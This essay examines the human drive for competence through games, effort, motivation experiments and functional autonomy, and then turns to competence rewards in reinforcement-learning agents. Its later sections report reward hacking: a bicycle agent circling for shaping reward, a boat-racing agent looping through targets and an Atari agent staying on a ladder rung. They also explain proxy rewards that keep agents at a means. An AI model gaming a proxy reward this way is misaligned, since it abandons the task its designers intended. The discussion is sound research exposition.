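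Most amateur players never earn money from their games, so income can't explain much of why they play. Rank and company are harder to rule out, because even an online game against a stranger usually changes a player's rating. If amateurs play for rank, they should care much less about games that nobody records, and if they play for company, a computer should be a poor substitute for a person.

Solitary puzzles come closer to isolating the pursuit of skill. The people who worked through Microsoft's FreeCell deals, for example, had no opponent or prize. An experimenter could go further by letting chess players choose between rated and unrated games against opponents of the same strength, without telling them whether each opponent was a person or a program. Any time they spent on unrated games against programs would be hard to attribute to rank or company, though they might play some of those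 games just to pass the time.

### Video games

Video game designers can control how often a player succeeds and how quickly she learns the result. Those who aim for even odds of success draw partly on the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's theory of flow, a state of deep absorption that he thought people reach when a challenge just matches their ability.

A game can satisfy effectance without making the player feel competent. Deterding and colleagues use the example of *Hades*, an action game in which every press of the attack button sets off a burst of light and sound. A player may fail to clear a room of monsters and still enjoy each burst. White's theory implies that the pleasure should fade if she keeps using the same weapon, and that she should then want to try another weapon, or eventually another game.

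In 2006 Richard Ryan, Scott Rigby and Andrew Przybylski reported that players who felt more competent during a game tended to enjoy it more and to want to play it again. Feelings of autonomy also mattered, as did relatedness in multiplayer games. This is reasonably good evidence that competence is part of the appeal of games, though people who like a game may also rate their own competence more generously.

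The evidence that players want to be challenged is weaker. Self-determination theorists recommend challenges that people sometimes fail, but Deterding and colleagues point out that these theorists also concede there is little evidence that occasional failure motivates anyone. Most studies have found only that praise and success increase intrinsic motivation and that criticism and failure reduce it.

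Gaming seriously damages other parts of life for a minority of players. In 2019 the World Health Organization's member states approved a new edition of its classification of diseases, which includes "gaming disorder". A person with the disorder can't control her gaming, gives it increasing priority over other activities and continues despite the harm. The pattern must be severe enough to impair her work, family life or health, and must normally last at least a year.

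Estimates of the disorder's prevalence vary widely. In a 2021 meta-analysis of 53 studies, Matthew Stevens and colleagues estimated a worldwide prevalence of about 3%. When they kept only the studies with the most careful sampling, the estimate fell to about 2%, but with an uncertainty range of 0.2% to 17%. In a 2017 paper, Przybylski, Netta Weinstein and Kou Murayama surveyed adults in four countries using the American Psychiatric Association's proposed criteria, and estimated that between 0.3% and 1% of the general population might qualify for a diagnosis. The figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different questionnaires and some surveyed only people who play games.

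Some researchers opposed the diagnosis from the start. They argued that its criteria borrowed too much from those for gambling and drug use, and that heavy gaming may be a way of coping with depression or loneliness. Supporters answered that some people plainly need treatment and that a diagnosis makes it easier to get.

Roughly one or two per cent seems a fair guess for the share of people whose gaming seriously harms them, but even an accurate figure wouldn't show how often a competence drive causes the harm. Someone who plays for 12 hours a day may want to improve, but she may also be avoiding her problems, keeping up with her friends or hoping for a good random prize. Excessive competence-seeking would account for only some of these cases.

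### Achievement and having children

The drive for mastery might, on balance, lower reproduction in modern conditions, because years spent on a difficult skill could leave less time for raising children. In many countries, women with more education have fewer children on average. But education reflects many things besides a wish for mastery, including family wealth, career prospects and access to contraception. People who expect to have no children may also study for longer because they have the time.

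Studies that address some of these problems have had mixed results. Karin Monstad, Carol Propper and Kjell Salvanes (2008) examined a reform that required Norwegian children to stay in school longer. The women it affected had their first children later but did not have fewer children overall. Martin Kolk and Kieron Barclay (2019) used Swedish military conscription records and found that men who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability had more children, even in comparisons between brothers. In Iceland, Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) found that people who carried more of the genetic variants associated with longer education had slightly fewer children.

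None of these researchers measured how much people enjoy becoming good at things. A man can score well on a cognitive test and have no interest in improving at anything, and a teenager may stay at school only because the law requires it. Some of the most dedicated people also have children because their skill brings them money or admirers. There is no good evidence that the adult competence drive lowers fertility, and little evidence that it doesn't.

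### Television and the preference for less effort

Most people spend their free time on activities less demanding than Go. In the American Time Use Survey for 2024, people aged 15 and over watched television for about two and a half hours a day, around half of their leisure time. They spent roughly half an hour on games and leisure use of computers combined, and less than that on sport and exercise. These categories are crude, since web browsing is grouped with chess and some people watch television to learn a language. But if adults had a strong and general drive to improve, the gap between television and these other activities would probably be smaller.

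People may choose television because work has tired them, and some satisfy their need for competence on the job. But people also avoid effort in experiments. Wouter Kool and colleagues (2010) let participants choose repeatedly between two decks of cards. Each card called for one of two simple judgements about a number, and the type of judgement changed much more often in one deck. Most participants gradually came to prefer the deck with fewer changes, though the choice had no other consequences.

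People avoid the effort of switching between two judgements, yet some climb mountains for fun. In *The Effort Paradox* (2018), Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola argue that people treat effort as a drawback but sometimes value it as well. Effort can make a result seem more valuable, as when people prize furniture they have assembled themselves. Sometimes people also seek out the effort itself, as mountaineers do. They might value it because it proves their ability, because it gives their achievement meaning, or because they have learned to like it from past rewards.

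Suits's definition partly resolves the paradox. A golfer who walks for four hours after a ball may still take the lift to her office, because the stairs aren't part of any game she has chosen to play. The children who followed a spiral path to fetch stickers made the same distinction, taking the direct route when they were helping. Kool's decks gave participants nothing to master and no result to be proud of, so the experiment is weak evidence against a competence drive. It does show that people need some further attraction before they choose effort.

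Mastery can remove that attraction, since a player who wins every game may get bored. Deterding and colleagues point out that a theory of competence has to explain why people don't sit in a corner popping bubble wrap forever. But some players are less prone to boredom than others, as Bob K.'s thousands of wins show.

People also differ in how much they like mental effort, which psychologists measure with a questionnaire on the "need for cognition". Andrew Westbrook and colleagues (2013) offered people a choice between a hard memory task and an easier one that paid less. High scorers on the questionnaire gave up less money to avoid the hard task, but even they usually needed some extra pay to do it.

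### How strong, general and costly is the drive?

In some adults, the drive is strong enough to sustain years of unpaid practice at things they know to be useless. For most people, it seems weaker than the desire to rest. In the monster-guessing game described earlier, 28% of the players who were free to choose what to do mastered every family they could learn. That percentage comes from one online game and can't represent adults in general, but it fits the time-use figures better than the idea that nearly everyone would practice as Bob K. does if they could.

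A milder form of mastery motivation may still be very common. A person who watches television every evening may also do a crossword on the train or try to beat her best time at the swimming pool. Perhaps most people enjoy getting better at something when the opportunity is nearby and it is easy to start, and only a few organise their lives around it.

Adults who pursue skills they don't need usually give up time, which many of them would otherwise have spent in front of a screen. The loss is much greater for the small group whose gaming damages their health or work, and for climbers who die on mountains, though thrill-seeking and the desire for admiration may explain some of those deaths.

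## How a means becomes an end within a lifetime

An inborn competence drive is a reward that lasts for life, so people who follow it can't show us what happens when a reward stops. But people also learn skills for external rewards, such as wages, and some keep using them after those rewards stop. A bookkeeper, for example, might learn to add long columns of figures in her head because her job requires it, and still do it every morning after she retires. Cases like hers are the closest human evidence for the strong conclusion, that an agent goes on pursuing competence after the reward has stopped.

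How close they come depends on why she continues. She may have enjoyed arithmetic all along, so her wages were never the only reward. Years of earning money from it may have taught her to enjoy it, so that a learned reward replaced the original one. Or she may get nothing out of it now and do it anyway, which would match the strong conclusion exactly.

### Mill, Woodworth and Allport

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill used money as an example of a means that becomes an end. Coins are no more desirable in themselves than shiny pebbles, and people first want them for what they buy. Yet many people want to own money more than they want to spend it, and that desire can keep growing even as they lose interest in what money buys. Mill thought the same could happen with virtue. A child might tell the truth at first to stay out of trouble, and later come to value honesty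 for itself.

Mill believed that people ultimately desire only happiness, so he had to explain how anyone could desire money or virtue for its own sake. He answered that such things become part of a person's happiness, because she enjoys having them and suffers when she lacks them. On this account, a miser still gets a reward from his money. But Mill also described people of settled character who carry out their purposes even when their pleasure in them has greatly diminished, which he attributed to habit.

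Robert Woodworth gave a similar account in 1918. Allport's *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) explains that Woodworth distinguished mechanisms, ways of behaving that serve a purpose, from drives, which set mechanisms going. A hungry man might learn to make fishing nets because nets lead to fish. Over time, he may want to make nets even when he isn't hungry, and the mechanism has then become a drive. *A History of Human Motivation Theories*, by Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, reports that Woodworth thought a reward or punishment could start an activity, but that the activity would run freely only once it had its own drive.

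Allport used the term "functional autonomy" for an adult motive that grew out of an earlier one but no longer depends on it. One of his examples is a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea now that he is a wealthy banker. Another is a craftsman who once needed to do careful work to earn security and praise. He still can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when builders around him make more money from shoddy work. The craftsman is the better example for competence, because the sailor may miss being at sea without missing the use of his skills.

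The psychologist William McDougall had objected that if practice turns mechanisms into drives, the most practised mechanisms should be the strongest drives. Yet adults rarely walk or get dressed for the sake of it. Allport accepted the point and revised Woodworth's claim, arguing that a skill motivates people only while it is incomplete. A learner driver is eager to drive, but once driving becomes automatic she does it only to get somewhere. The craftsman's interest lasts because his work is never perfect.

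Allport's revision makes functional autonomy look much like a desire for improvement. The revision doesn't easily explain Bob K., who played FreeCell about as close to perfectly as a person can, although he could always aim for a longer streak.

Allport also collected experimental evidence of varying relevance. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it when they were full. Rats whose ears had been irritated were still scratching them a month later, when a microscope showed no trace of irritation. Factory workers who had sped up for a bonus kept to the faster pace after their employers withdrew it. Some molluscs that burrow with the tide kept the same rhythm for several days in a laboratory. In all these cases behaviour outlasted its original cause, but the molluscs had clearly not adopted burrowing as an end in itself.

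A habit and an intrinsic goal can look the same until the usual behavior is blocked. Someone with a goal then looks for another way to reach it, while someone acting from habit only repeats the old behavior. Allport also chose his examples because the motive had survived. Plenty of people do a job for 30 years and never miss it after they stop, and he had no estimate of how often a means becomes an end.

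### The hidden-reward objection

A sceptic can always say that some reward still maintains the behaviour. B. F. Skinner's operant psychology explains behaviour by its external consequences, and on this view an apparently unrewarded activity is one whose reward researchers haven't yet identified. The former sailor might miss the excitement or the company, and the craftsman might want to avoid the embarrassment of bad work.

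Allport considered a related explanation, that old associations trigger the behaviour. For example, an angler whose best trips took place in warm June weather may feel like fishing on any such day. Allport replied that chance reminders can't explain why people seek out opportunities to pursue their interests and overcome obstacles to them. This is a reasonable objection to the theory about reminders, but it doesn't rule out that the angler enjoys fishing, since people also seek out things they enjoy and overcome obstacles to them.

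An experiment could rule out part of the objection. Researchers would give two randomly chosen groups the same unfamiliar task for several weeks. One group's pay would depend on the task, and the other group would receive the same amounts whatever they did. The researchers would then stop the payments, tell everyone, and leave people alone with the task and other things to do. Both groups could get whatever pleasure the task itself offers, so if the first group spent more time on it, the difference would have to come from the task's past connection to pay.

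The researchers would also have to keep watching for months, because a difference that lasted only an afternoon would be poor evidence that the task had become an end. Hull called something a "secondary reinforcer" if it became rewarding by often accompanying another reward, as the sound of a tin opener might for a cat. He thought that a secondary reinforcer loses its power unless the original reward follows it from time to time. If he was right, a learned taste for the task should fade once the original reward stops.

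Even a lasting difference could mean that people had learned to enjoy the task. To show that they continued without any reward at all, researchers would have to take the enjoyment away. Christopher Adams (1982) did something like this with rats. He trained them to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unappealing by making the rats ill after they ate them. When the rats next had access to the lever, in a test without pellets, those that had earned 100 pellets in training pressed less than rats that still liked the pellets, but those that had earned 500 pressed about as much. So behaviour can outlast the value of its reward, at least briefly and in rats. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce the same kind of habit in people by giving them more training.

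Pressing one familiar lever is also much narrower than pursuing competence. An intrinsic goal should carry over to tasks that nobody has rewarded, so experiments on transfer between tasks are more informative.

### Learned industriousness

Eisenberger (1992), in *Learned Industriousness*, proposed that people can learn to like effort in general. He assumed that effort feels much the same whether someone is lifting weights or solving equations, and that the feeling is normally unpleasant. If a reward repeatedly follows hard work, the feeling becomes a secondary reinforcer and people mind it less. They should then work harder at other tasks too.

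Eisenberger reviewed many experiments that fit this prediction. In one, some rats got food each time they ran down an alley, while others got it only after 15 runs. All the rats then learned to press a lever that delivered food every time. When the food stopped, the rats that had needed 15 runs pressed more than the others.

In one experiment, some college students worked on difficult anagrams. The researchers paired each of them with another student, who got an easy anagram whenever the first had succeeded and an impossible one whenever the first had failed. Both therefore succeeded equally often, but only the students with difficult anagrams had to work hard to succeed. Those students later persisted longer than their partners on visual puzzles that had no solution.

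Some of the effects lasted beyond a single session. In one experiment, rats could press a stiff lever for two food pellets or a light one for a single pellet. Rats previously required to run five round trips for each reward became more willing to press the stiff lever, and remained so over 12 test sessions. In another, attendants in a psychiatric hospital asked depressed patients to help with chores. The attendants thanked some patients after every chore and others only after four or five. Patients who had done more chores for each thank-you later spent longer sorting cards for a psychologist. They sorted less from one session to the next, but still more than the other patients in all four sessions.

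But these longer experiments kept rewarding the participants. The stiff lever still delivered food, and the psychologist thanked the patients for their sorting. The results show that past rewards can make animals and people more willing to work for new ones, but not that they come to want effort without a reward.

In the experiments without rewards, the participants didn't know that the rewards had ended. A rat used to running 15 times for a meal will presumably take longer to notice that the food has stopped. A student who has just solved several difficult anagrams has some reason to think they can also solve a difficult visual puzzle.

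Howard Rachlin suggested a similar explanation, that participants learn a rule that persistence is rewarded. Eisenberger replied that rats also worked harder later if they had pressed a stiffer lever, even when they hadn't pressed it more often or for longer. He also pointed out that the rats choosing between two levers already knew what reward each one gave. These are good reasons to doubt that this rule explains everything, though the evidence comes from experiments with food.

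In another experiment, one tester required students to find five differences between each pair of cartoons, and a second tester required only one. Students later wrote an essay for one of the two testers, and those writing for the demanding tester wrote longer and better essays. Eisenberger's theory allows for this, because a stimulus that regularly accompanies rewarded effort should strengthen the taste for effort. But the students may simply have learned how much each tester expected of them.

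### Paying people for mental effort

In *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (2022), Clay, Mlynski and colleagues tested the idea with people who knew that the payments had ended. The 121 participants in their first experiment were students at a German university. Each saw a series of letters and had to spot when a letter matched the one shown one, two or three places earlier. Looking three places back is much harder than looking back one. After each of 15 blocks, participants received between 1 and 60 cents.

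For 63 of them, the payment depended on effort. Harder blocks paid more, and within each level of difficulty the amount depended on how strongly the participant's heart responded to the task. The other 58 received amounts chosen at random from the same ranges. None of the participants learned what determined the payments.

Everyone then solved 50 addition problems and chose how difficult they should be, from level 1 to level 5. The researchers told them they would receive no money and no feedback. They also said the experimenter couldn't see the screen, so that nobody would choose hard problems to impress her. That claim was false, and the researchers excluded seven people who had suspected it was.

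People whose pay had depended on effort chose an average difficulty of 3.10, compared with 2.87 in the other group. The difference was statistically significant after adjustment for how good people thought they were at mathematics (p = 0.029), but just short of significance without it (p = 0.055).

Clay and colleagues then ran five online experiments with 1,457 people in total. They couldn't measure heart responses over the internet, so they based payments only on the difficulty of each block. Two of the five experiments, including the largest, with 500 people, produced a significant difference. The combined effect was d = 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.33. The d value is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.22 means a random person from the effort-paid group would choose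 harder problems than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time.

The effect is small, but training took only about 15 minutes. People in the effort-paid groups solved as many problems correctly as the others at each level of difficulty, so they weren't choosing hard problems and then giving up on them. The preference didn't fade during the 50 problems. However, the arithmetic came straight after the training, and the researchers didn't retest anyone on a later day. They acknowledge that they can't rule out a short-lived bias, in which people keep choosing hard tasks because those tasks have just paid well.

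Another possibility is that people in the control group, who were paid at random, learned that effort makes no difference and so chose easier problems than they otherwise would have. Without a group that was never paid, we can't tell how much of the gap came from this effect and how much came from the other group wanting more effort.

Clay and colleagues also distinguish wanting effort from liking it. People might choose harder sums because effort has become pleasant, or because it has come to signal reward and so attracts them without being pleasant. The second explanation would be closer to the strong conclusion, but the researchers measured choices, not enjoyment, so their results can't show which is right.

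A separate team, Lin and colleagues (2024), found weaker evidence. *A Comment on "An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort"* (Brooker and Lo Iacono, 2025) describes the team's evidence as mixed on whether paying for effort made people choose harder versions of an unrelated, unpaid task, and as limited on whether people chose harder tasks at all once the rewards had ended. Brooker and Lo Iacono reproduced the main findings from the original data and found that other statistical assumptions made little difference. This makes a calculation error less likely, but it doesn't show whether the findings would hold for new participants.

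### When payment reduces interest

Other research found that rewards can have the opposite effect. *Beyond Reinforcement* describes three studies that Edward Deci published in 1971. In the first, 24 people came to three sessions to solve puzzles with three-dimensional blocks. In the middle of each session, the experimenter left them alone for eight minutes with the puzzles and some magazines. Half of them earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved in the second session, and nobody earned anything in the third. Between the first and third sessions, the time people spent on the puzzles while left alone fell by more in the paid group than in the unpaid group.

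The difference was only marginally significant, and the next study was even smaller. Deci observed two teams of four headline writers at a student newspaper and paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments ended, the unpaid team kept getting faster while the paid team improved little. Deci took speed as a sign of intrinsic motivation, but people can also write quickly because they want to finish. In his third study, he replaced money with praise, and the praised group stayed interested in the puzzles while the control group's interest declined.

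Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) produced clearer evidence with 51 preschool children who already liked drawing. They promised some children a "good player" award for drawing, surprised others with the same award afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, the children who had expected an award spent about 9% of their free play time drawing, compared with 18% for those surprised with one and 17% for those given none. The award itself can't have caused the difference, since the surprised children got it too.

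Deci's explanation is that rewards both control people and inform them. A child who draws to earn an award may start to see drawing as something she does for awards, which weakens her sense of choosing it freely. Praise for doing well can support her need for competence by showing her that she is competent. In a later study, Ryan, Mims and Koestner found that praise increased intrinsic motivation only when it was informative, not when it felt controlling.

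In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined the results of 128 experiments. The table shows how different rewards affected the time people freely chose to spend on the rewarded activity after the reward had ended. A negative d means that rewarded people spent less time on it than unrewarded people.

| What people received a reward for | Effect on later free-choice time (d) |
|---|---|
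| Taking part in the activity | −0.40 |
| Completing it | −0.36 |
| Doing it well | −0.28 |
| No material reward, only positive feedback | +0.33 |

The three negative effects are larger than the positive effect Clay and colleagues found. They are also evidence against the idea that a means readily becomes an end. If the bookkeeper had loved arithmetic before her first job, these results suggest that years of being paid for it might have left her less inclined to do it in retirement.

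Eisenberger was also one of the main critics of this research. In a 1996 analysis, he and Judy Cameron argued that harm from rewards is rare and easy to avoid. Deci and his co-authors replied in 1999 that the analysis used wrong numbers and had misclassified some studies. *Beyond Reinforcement*, which Ryan co-wrote, treats the matter as mostly settled. But in 2001 Cameron, Katherine Banko and David Pierce published another analysis, in which rewards increased the free-choice time people spent on activities they had found dull. They also found that on interesting activities, material rewards did harm when people expected them and they depended only loosely on performance. Unlike Deci's group, they found no harm from rewards for good performance.

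The two sides therefore agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. An expected prize for taking part in something enjoyable tends to reduce later interest, while informative praise tends to increase it. When a task is dull, people have little interest for a reward to reduce, and the reward may keep them at it long enough to find something they like. Allport's student who takes a compulsory course and ends up devoted to the subject could be an example.

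### Whether the two sets of findings conflict

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments measured different things. Deci and Lepper recorded whether people went back to the activity that had earned the reward. Eisenberger and Clay tested how much effort people chose to make, or made, on a different activity. Clay and colleagues switched from the letter task to arithmetic partly because they thought payment might put people off the letters. Someone who has earned money from difficult crosswords could lose interest in crosswords and still choose a harder sudoku.

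The rewards differed too. Lepper's children knew they were drawing for an award, while Clay's participants had to guess why some blocks paid more than others. If rewards reduce interest by making people feel controlled, a payment with no stated conditions might reduce it less.

The theories still disagree about why this happens. If effort becomes attractive because money follows it, difficult puzzles that earned money should also become more attractive, but Deci found signs of the reverse. And a theory about feeling controlled does not obviously explain why payment for a memory task should make people choose harder sums. Some evidence suggests that the pleasure of the original activity does decline. In 2010, Kou Murayama and colleagues scanned the brains of people trying to stop a stopwatch at the right moment. After payments for success ended, the people who had earned them showed less activity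 in brain regions that respond to reward than people who had received an unexpected payment of similar size, and they also played less in their free time.

One experiment could test both theories. Researchers would pay some people for effort on the letter task, pay others at random and pay a third group nothing. They would then offer everyone both the letter task and the arithmetic without pay, once on the same day and again some weeks later. If both sets of findings are right, people paid for effort should avoid the letter task but choose harder sums. If people paid at random chose easier sums than the unpaid group, discouragement would explain part of the original result. The later test would be most relevant to the bookkeeper's case, because she has carried on long after her last pay packet.

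## Rewarding competence in artificial agents

Engineers write an artificial agent's reward function, so they control and know exactly what earns reward. Psychologists have less control over what people find rewarding, since they can stop paying students for a task but can't switch off any pleasure the students take in it. Engineers have written many kinds of competence reward, and Lintunen and colleagues match several of them to the four facets of competence described earlier.

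The table gives four examples. In the formulas, s and s′ are the agent's situations before and after an action, and g is the goal or skill it is working on. The symbol φ stands for a learned summary of a situation as a list of numbers, and the double bars give the distance between two summaries.

| What earns the reward | System | Formula | After the agent masters a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact on the environment | RIDE | ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ÷ √N(s′) | Shrinks as the situation becomes familiar |
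| Skills that are easy to tell apart | DIAYN | log q | Stays at its highest value |
| Closeness to a chosen goal | RIG | −‖φ(s′) − φ(g)‖ | Stays at its highest value |
| Learning progress | CURIOUS | Change in success rate | Falls to zero |

RIDE rewards an agent for changing things it can control. The reward is the size of the change in the agent's learned summary of its situation, divided by the square root of the number of times the agent has been in the new situation. If opening a door changes the summary by 2 units, the agent earns a reward of 2 the first time and 0.2 the hundredth time. White's effectance fades with familiarity in much the same way. RIDE's reward doesn't track skill, because it fades even if the agent still opens the door clumsily.

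In DIAYN, the system picks one of a fixed set of numbered skills at random, and a second network predicts the number from the agent's situation. The agent's reward is the natural logarithm of q, the probability the network gives to the right number, so the maximum reward is zero. If there are four skills and the network can't tell them apart, q is 0.25 and the reward is −1.39. If the network gives the right number a probability of 99%, the reward is −0.01. Simulated bodies trained this way have learned to run, hop and flip. But the reward doesn't depend on whether a skill is useful, and an agent that stood still in a different corner for each of four skills could get almost as much reward as one that learned to run, hop and flip.

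RIG agents make up their own goals, such as an arrangement of objects, and earn more reward the closer they get to them. An agent that can already reach a goal still earns the maximum each time it does so. RIG therefore rewards task performance, and the agent, like a pianist who enjoys playing well, has no reason to stop once it is good at something.

### How CURIOUS chooses what to practise

A reward for learning progress behaves differently. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) used learning progress to train a simulated robot arm at a table with two cubes. The arm could practise several groups of goals, such as reaching a point with its gripper, pushing a cube, or stacking one cube on the other. Some versions added cubes it could never reach.

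In about one attempt in ten, the agent tests itself on a randomly chosen group and records a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Its competence in that group is its average score over a fixed number of recent tests. Its learning progress, LP, is that average minus the average over the same number of tests before them. The probability of practising group i is then

p(i) = ε ÷ N + (1 − ε) × |LP(i)| ÷ (sum of |LP| over all groups),

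where N is the number of groups and ε, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the agent's practice is random.

Suppose three groups of goals have learning progress of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and ε is 0.4. Random practice gives each group 0.4 ÷ 3, or about 0.13. The remaining 0.6 goes to the groups in proportion to their progress, adding 0.15 for the second and 0.45 for the third. The probabilities are about 0.13, 0.28 and 0.58. The first group might contain goals the agent has mastered or goals it can't achieve at all. Either way, the agent tries them only occasionally, which is enough to notice if something changes.

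The vertical bars mean that the formula uses only the size of LP, not its sign. The agent practices a skill that is getting worse by 0.3 as much as one that is improving by 0.3, so it goes back to skills it is forgetting.

In CURIOUS, progress determines only what the agent practises. The policy that moves the arm earns 0 when it achieves the current goal, however long ago it learned to do so, and −1 when it doesn't. A designer could use progress as the policy's reward instead, but the two uses may have different side effects.

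The signal fades after mastery, but like a person who enjoys improving, an agent that follows it could move on to other skills that nobody needs. In a sufficiently varied world, it might never run out of them. Chance can also look like progress. Suppose a task succeeds half the time whatever the agent does, and each average covers 100 tests. The two averages will typically differ by about 0.06 through luck alone, and ignoring the sign makes every difference count as progress. In the example above, this task would be more than half as attractive as the second group, where the agent really is learning.

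### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A competence reward reinforces a means to something else, and engineers have long known that such rewards can backfire. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride to a goal. To speed up learning, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because each lap brought a reward for heading towards the goal and no penalty for heading back.

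Toryn Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) includes a simpler version of the problem. An agent moves along a short row of positions towards a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and each earlier step gives −1. If designers add a bonus of 3 for each step forward, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, for a total of 1. With no discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough will collect more reward than one that goes straight to the goal.

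The solution is to charge the agent for going backwards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually an estimate of how valuable it is to be there. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. In the simpler problem, with γ = 1, the positions before the goal could have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward earns 3 − 1 = 2 and a step back earns −3 − 1 = −4. The pair costs 2, exactly as it would without a bonus.

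The same cancellation happens over any route. If an agent visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its total discounted bonus is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonus changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form will change the best policy in some environments.

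A potential-based bonus can still help an agent learn, because it gives feedback long before the agent reaches the goal. If Φ were exactly the value of each state, the agent would need to look only one step ahead. As mentioned earlier, such a bonus is equivalent to changing the agent's starting value estimates, which Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*.

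The theorem doesn't directly cover most competence rewards, because they depend on what an agent has learned or how often it has been somewhere, as well as on its current situation. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) extended the theorem by treating the agent's knowledge as part of the state. They proved that potential-based bonuses defined on this expanded state can't lead an agent to sacrifice the real reward in meta-reinforcement learning, where agents learn how to learn. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they proved that such bonuses resist this problem if the potential is bounded and never falls.

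This suggests a way to make competence rewards safer. If the potential is the agent's success rate at a skill, then the bonus, leaving out discounting, is the change in that rate, which is close to the capacity-growth equation from psychology. An agent that improves from 0.2 to 0.9, falls back to 0.2 and relearns the skill earns 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.7 = 0.7, the same as if it had learned the skill once. If the bonus were the absolute change, which the CURIOUS selection rule uses, the same history would earn 2.1, and an agent whose policy received that reward could earn more by deliberately getting worse. CURIOUS avoids this incentive because its policy is not rewarded for progress.

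### When a small reward keeps an agent at the means

Even a small bonus without the cancelling term can cause serious trouble. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with an environment that has three states: a common state, a means and an end. The agent can try to leave the common state, but each attempt succeeds with a probability of only ε. From the means, it can stay or move to the end, and the move always succeeds. After the end, it returns to the common state.

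The true reward is 0 in the common state, −1 at the means and a large number M at the end. Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best any policy can do.

Now suppose the designers use a proxy, an imperfect substitute for the true reward, that gives the agent 1 at the means instead of −1. The rewards in the other two states are correct. The table shows the average reward per step under each policy.

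| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Go to the means and stay there | −1 | 1 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |

Under the proxy, the agent gets almost five times as much reward by staying at the means as by going on to the end, but staying is the worst possible policy under the true reward. The reward at the means is only a twentieth of the reward at the end, but that is more than enough to keep the agent there. With these numbers, any proxy reward above about 0.2 would be enough.

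The result depends on how long the agent has to wait for another chance. If ε were 0.1, a full cycle would take 12 steps and earn 21 under the proxy, or 1.75 per step, so the agent would do better to keep moving. The result also depends on how much the agent values future rewards. Marklund and colleagues assume that it maximises its long-run average reward. If it instead discounted future rewards with γ = 0.9, staying at the means forever would be worth 10, while moving on would be worth about 20. With γ = 0.99, the values would be 100 and about 41, so the more far-sighted agent would get stuck.

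A potential-based bonus would not have this effect. If the means had a potential of 1 and the other states had 0, then, again without discounting, the agent would gain 1 on arriving, earn nothing for staying, and lose 1 on leaving.

Many systems learn a reward function from human choices. Marklund and colleagues studied how this reward can be distorted because people often choose something for what they expect it to lead to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but care about her health. A system that takes her choice as a sign of what she enjoys will treat a means as an end. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, a common method of learning rewards from choices makes this mistake. They also mention that designers often reward means deliberately to speed up learning.

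Applying the example to competence rewards is an inference, but a fairly natural one. According to Marklund and colleagues, the danger arises when an agent can reach the valuable end only rarely but can return to the means as often as it likes. Practice often fits this description. A warehouse robot might have one lorry to load each day but could try out new grips all day. If lorries arrived every few minutes, a small bonus for new grips might do no harm. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers only the three-state environment, and they leave a more general result for future work.

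### Agents that prolonged the game

The same pattern has appeared in video games. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and others, who trained agents on Atari games with reward functions learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward function rewarded the agent for reaching the top of the ladder, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In a boat-racing game that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described in 2016, an agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. It circled through the same few targets and never finished the race.

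Neither bonus rewarded competence as such. Curiosity rewards come somewhat closer, since an agent usually receives them for encountering things it can't yet predict. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes an experiment with the table-tennis game *Pong* in which curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles and received no reward for scoring points. They learned to keep the ball in play for longer and longer, until the rallies lasted so long that the game's software malfunctioned. The colours on the screen changed drastically, and the agents could no longer play.

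An ordinary *Pong* player hits the ball well in order to win the point, but these agents had no reason to end a rally. They became skilled at returning the ball although no one rewarded them for it, presumably because a ball in play gave them more to be curious about. The researchers wanted to see what curiosity alone would produce, so this result was not a failure. However, the same reward would have been a poor choice for training agents to win points.

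These are old results from agents that played simple games. Current language models are very different, but engineers have also tried rewarding them for something like competence.

### Rewarding language models for being certain

Developers often train language models to reason by giving them problems with known answers and rewarding correct solutions. This works well for mathematics and programming, but someone has to supply the answers or write tests for the programs. To avoid that work, some researchers reward a model for being certain of what it writes. Although certainty is not the same as skill, a model that can solve a problem is often more certain than one that is guessing.

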